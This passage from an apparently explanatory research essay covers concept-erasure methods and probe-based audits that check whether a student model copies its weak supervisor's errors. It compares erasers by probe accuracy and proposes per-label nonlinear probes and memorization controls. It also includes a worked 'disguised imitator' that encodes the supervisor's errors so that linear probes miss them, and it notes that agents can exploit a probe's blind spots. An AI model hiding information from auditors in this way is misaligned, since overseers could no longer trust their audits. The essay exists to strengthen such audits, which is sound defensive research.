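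In a harder version, race was correlated with sentiment, split 80–20 in one sentiment class and 20–80 in the other. The new classifier reached 60.6% when the original adversary had been used in training, 63.8% to 69.4% with wider ones and 58.6% with five adversaries.

Knowing where a supervisor errs helps to predict its weak labels, whereas knowing an author's race didn't help to predict the task label in the balanced tests, so an adversary would probably remove less of the information about errors. Information about rare kinds of error may be especially likely to remain. Elazar and Goldberg found that tweets for which the new classifiers consistently predicted the author's race contained rarer words than tweets for which the predictions varied. They suggest that the encoder had seen those words too rarely to learn to hide what they revealed.

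### Nonlinear erasers and the probes used to test them

Linear probes can miss much of the information that a nonlinear probe finds, as the INLP test on GloVe word vectors showed. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated that test with another nonlinear classifier, which still recovered gender with 94.4% accuracy after INLP.

The paper's own method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a small neural network to predict the concept, moves each word's vector towards the point where that network is undecided, and repeats the process with a new network. The accuracy of a nonlinear support vector machine at predicting the concept fell to 69.9%. A support vector machine is a different kind of classifier from the networks that guided the erasure, so it is a better test than another such network, which might miss the same information.

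*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* uses a stricter test, trying several nonlinear classifiers and reporting the most accurate. In its main tests on gender and dialect, the best earlier methods left this classifier 8 to 14 points above chance, while Obliviator brought it down to about chance. Useful information was harder to keep when the erased concept correlated with the task in the data used for erasure. That could be a problem with supervisor B, whose errors all fall on true statements and so correlate with truth.

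Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar compared methods for erasing gender, safety and sycophancy from the activations of 13 language models. They trained a new two-layer network to recover each concept, and counted only edits that lowered accuracy on a related task by at most 5 points. Their method, MANCE++, first removes differences between the classes' averages and covariances. It then uses a neural probe to guide further edits, restricted to directions in which similar examples naturally vary.

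| Eraser | Average accuracy above guessing | Cases at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.7 points | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 points | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 points | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 34 of 38 |

Avitan and colleagues describe these scores as measurements under a fixed kind of probe, not guarantees. They report that linear methods had already removed sycophancy, the concept closest to a supervisor's beliefs. Gender was harder to remove because it correlates with profession, the information they wanted to keep.

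Two other methods limit what the edited activations can hold. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to produce activations independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the originals from those activations plus the concept. On biographies, a new classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, close to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed at 74%. With Obliviator, accuracy at predicting profession was 56% to 61% at the same level of erasure. The paper's guarantee assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false for supervisor B. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) matches the distributions of activations with and without the concept, and deletes more dimensions for stronger erasure. At its strongest settings, the accuracy of probes fell to near chance.

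In 2026 d_model, a group that trains AI agents to do interpretability research, asked language-model agents to invent erasure algorithms under the same experimental constraints as existing ones. Their erasers beat LEACE against nonlinear probes without doing more damage to other information. An agent that tries many designs against a probe may find one that exploits that probe's weaknesses, so an auditor should test such erasers with kinds of probes the agents never used.

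### Probing within each true label

Even a perfect nonlinear probe can miss an imitator if it looks at true and false statements together. Suppose that an auditor tests three students on supervisor A's 1,000 statements:

- The truthful student has an activation that marks double negatives, and it always answers correctly.
- The plain imitator has only the weak label *w* at the layer the auditor probes.
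- The disguised imitator spreads *w* over two activations. The first is +1 if the statement has an even number of letters and −1 otherwise, and the second is the first multiplied by *w*. A later layer multiplies the two to recover *w*.

If letter counts are even for half the statements with each combination of true and weak labels, the probes find these shares of the supervisor's 200 errors:

| Student | Linear probe, all statements | Linear probe, within each true label | Small neural network, within each true label | Errors the student copies |
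|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | All | All | All | 0 |
| Plain imitator | None | All | All | 200 |
| Disguised imitator | None | None | All | 200 |

The plain imitator passes the first two tests because A's answers alone don't show where A errs. Among true statements, however, every "false" answer from A is an error, so the imitator fails the third test.

Pont and Garth supplement their main measure with linear probes within each task class and a separate nonlinear probe. If the nonlinear probe covers all the classes together, the disguised imitator would pass both checks, so the auditor has to run nonlinear probes within each true label. A more elaborate disguise could pass those too, but the student's answers would still reveal the imitation.

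This test is still needed when the data is balanced. In experiments with correlated data, Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the new classifiers on balanced tweets so that a classifier couldn't predict race from sentiment. This prevents false alarms, but supervisor A's errors are already balanced between true and false statements, and the plain imitator still passes.

### Controls for memorization and weak probes

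Scoring a probe on new statements doesn't fully rule out memorization. If the supervisor misjudges several versions of the copper statement, a probe trained on some of them can learn to predict an error for any statement about copper. The auditor should therefore put all statements about a given subject in the same set, either training or test. To check for memorization, the auditor can assign a random label to each subject, then train and test the probe on different statements about the same subjects. A high score would show that the probe can identify subjects and memorize their labels.

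An untrained network with random weights provides another baseline. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed such a network for whether all the words of one sentence appear in another. The probe was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe can also fail because it has too little data. With 50 trusted statements and thousands of activations, it might miss information that is easy to read. The auditor can train the same kind of probe on the same statements to detect something the student must represent, such as whether the word "not" is present. If that probe fails too, the failure to find *e* is only weak evidence that *e* is absent.

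Mendelson and Belinkov also measure how easily a probe learns a property, using the formula

compression = bits needed to guess the labels / bits needed with the probe's help

The probe trains on a small part of the data and predicts the labels of the next part, then trains on both parts and predicts the part after that. The less probability the probe gave to the right label, the more bits that label takes to encode. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well therefore has a lower compression score than one that learns quickly, even if both end up equally accurate.

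### Information present and information used

Mendelson and Belinkov used these measures to compare the information in a model's activations with the model's answers. They studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often answer "yes" if the second sentence contains only words from the first, a shortcut that fails on pairs like "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".

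The debiasing methods they tested use a second, weaker model that relies on the shortcut. One of them reduces the weight of examples that this model already gets right, by training the main model on

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log q

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer. With γ at 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if *p* is 0.9 and 0.64 if *p* is 0.2, so the main model learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

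These are the results for models trained on the MultiNLI dataset:

| Model | Compression of overlap information | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned without debiasing | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned with this method | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The debiased model relied on word overlap much less, but overlap was easier to detect in its activations. Raising γ increased the effect. In six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, models that gave better answers tended to have more readable bias, although each comparison covered only six to eight models. On another dataset, however, two debiased models gave better answers than the ordinary one, and overlap was harder to detect in their activations. Probing within each task label showed the same trends as probing all examples together.

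A plausible reason for the pattern is that a model has to recognize a misleading cue to overrule it. The truthful student may do the same with double negatives. Suppose one of its activations, *r*, is +1 or −1 depending on how a statement reads when one negative is overlooked, which is how supervisor A reads it. Another activation, *d*, is −1 for double negatives and +1 otherwise. The student multiplies *r* by *d* to get the true answer. A linear probe on *d* detects all 200 of A's errors, even though the student copies none of them.

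If the later layers stay fixed, erasing *e* from this student with LEACE would make it an imitator that copies all 200 of A's errors instead of none. LEACE does not change *r*, because *r* averages 0 both on A's errors and on its correct labels. But it replaces *d* with its average of 0.6, so the student computes 0.6*r*, which always has the sign of A's label.

Editing a student's activations can show whether and how it uses information about its supervisor's errors. If removing that information makes the student copy more errors, the student was using it to answer correctly. If the student copies fewer, it was using the information to imitate the supervisor. If it copies just as many, that suggests it either didn't use the information or also had it elsewhere.

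It may take a nonlinear edit to reveal that a model still uses information left behind by a linear one. A commenter on d_model's post tried this on ESM-2, a model of protein sequences. The commenter first removed the average difference between two classes of protein structure, then edited the nonlinear shape of the classes. The second edit lowered the probability of the correct amino acid by 2%, which suggests that the model was still using some of the information the first edit had left.

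### Testing the student's answers

The last test requires statements that the supervisor is known to have mislabelled. The auditor counts how often the student gives the same wrong answers and, as Goel and colleagues did, compares this with the count for a copy of the student trained on true labels. The copy is needed because some statements are hard for any model. If the student repeats 30 of 200 errors and the copy repeats 28, the student has probably learned few of these errors from its supervisor.

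Passing the test is weaker evidence when the test contains few errors. If a student copies none of 10 randomly chosen errors, it could still copy up to 26% of such errors, at 95% confidence. If it copies none of 100, that upper limit falls to 3%, but finding 100 of supervisor A's errors takes about 500 trusted labels. The auditor should also report results separately for each kind of error, since a good average can hide a rare mistake that the student always copies.

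A student that fails the probe tests but answers truthfully doesn't need its information about the supervisor erased. However, further training on weak labels would reward it for using that information to imitate the supervisor, so the auditor should test its answers again after any such training.
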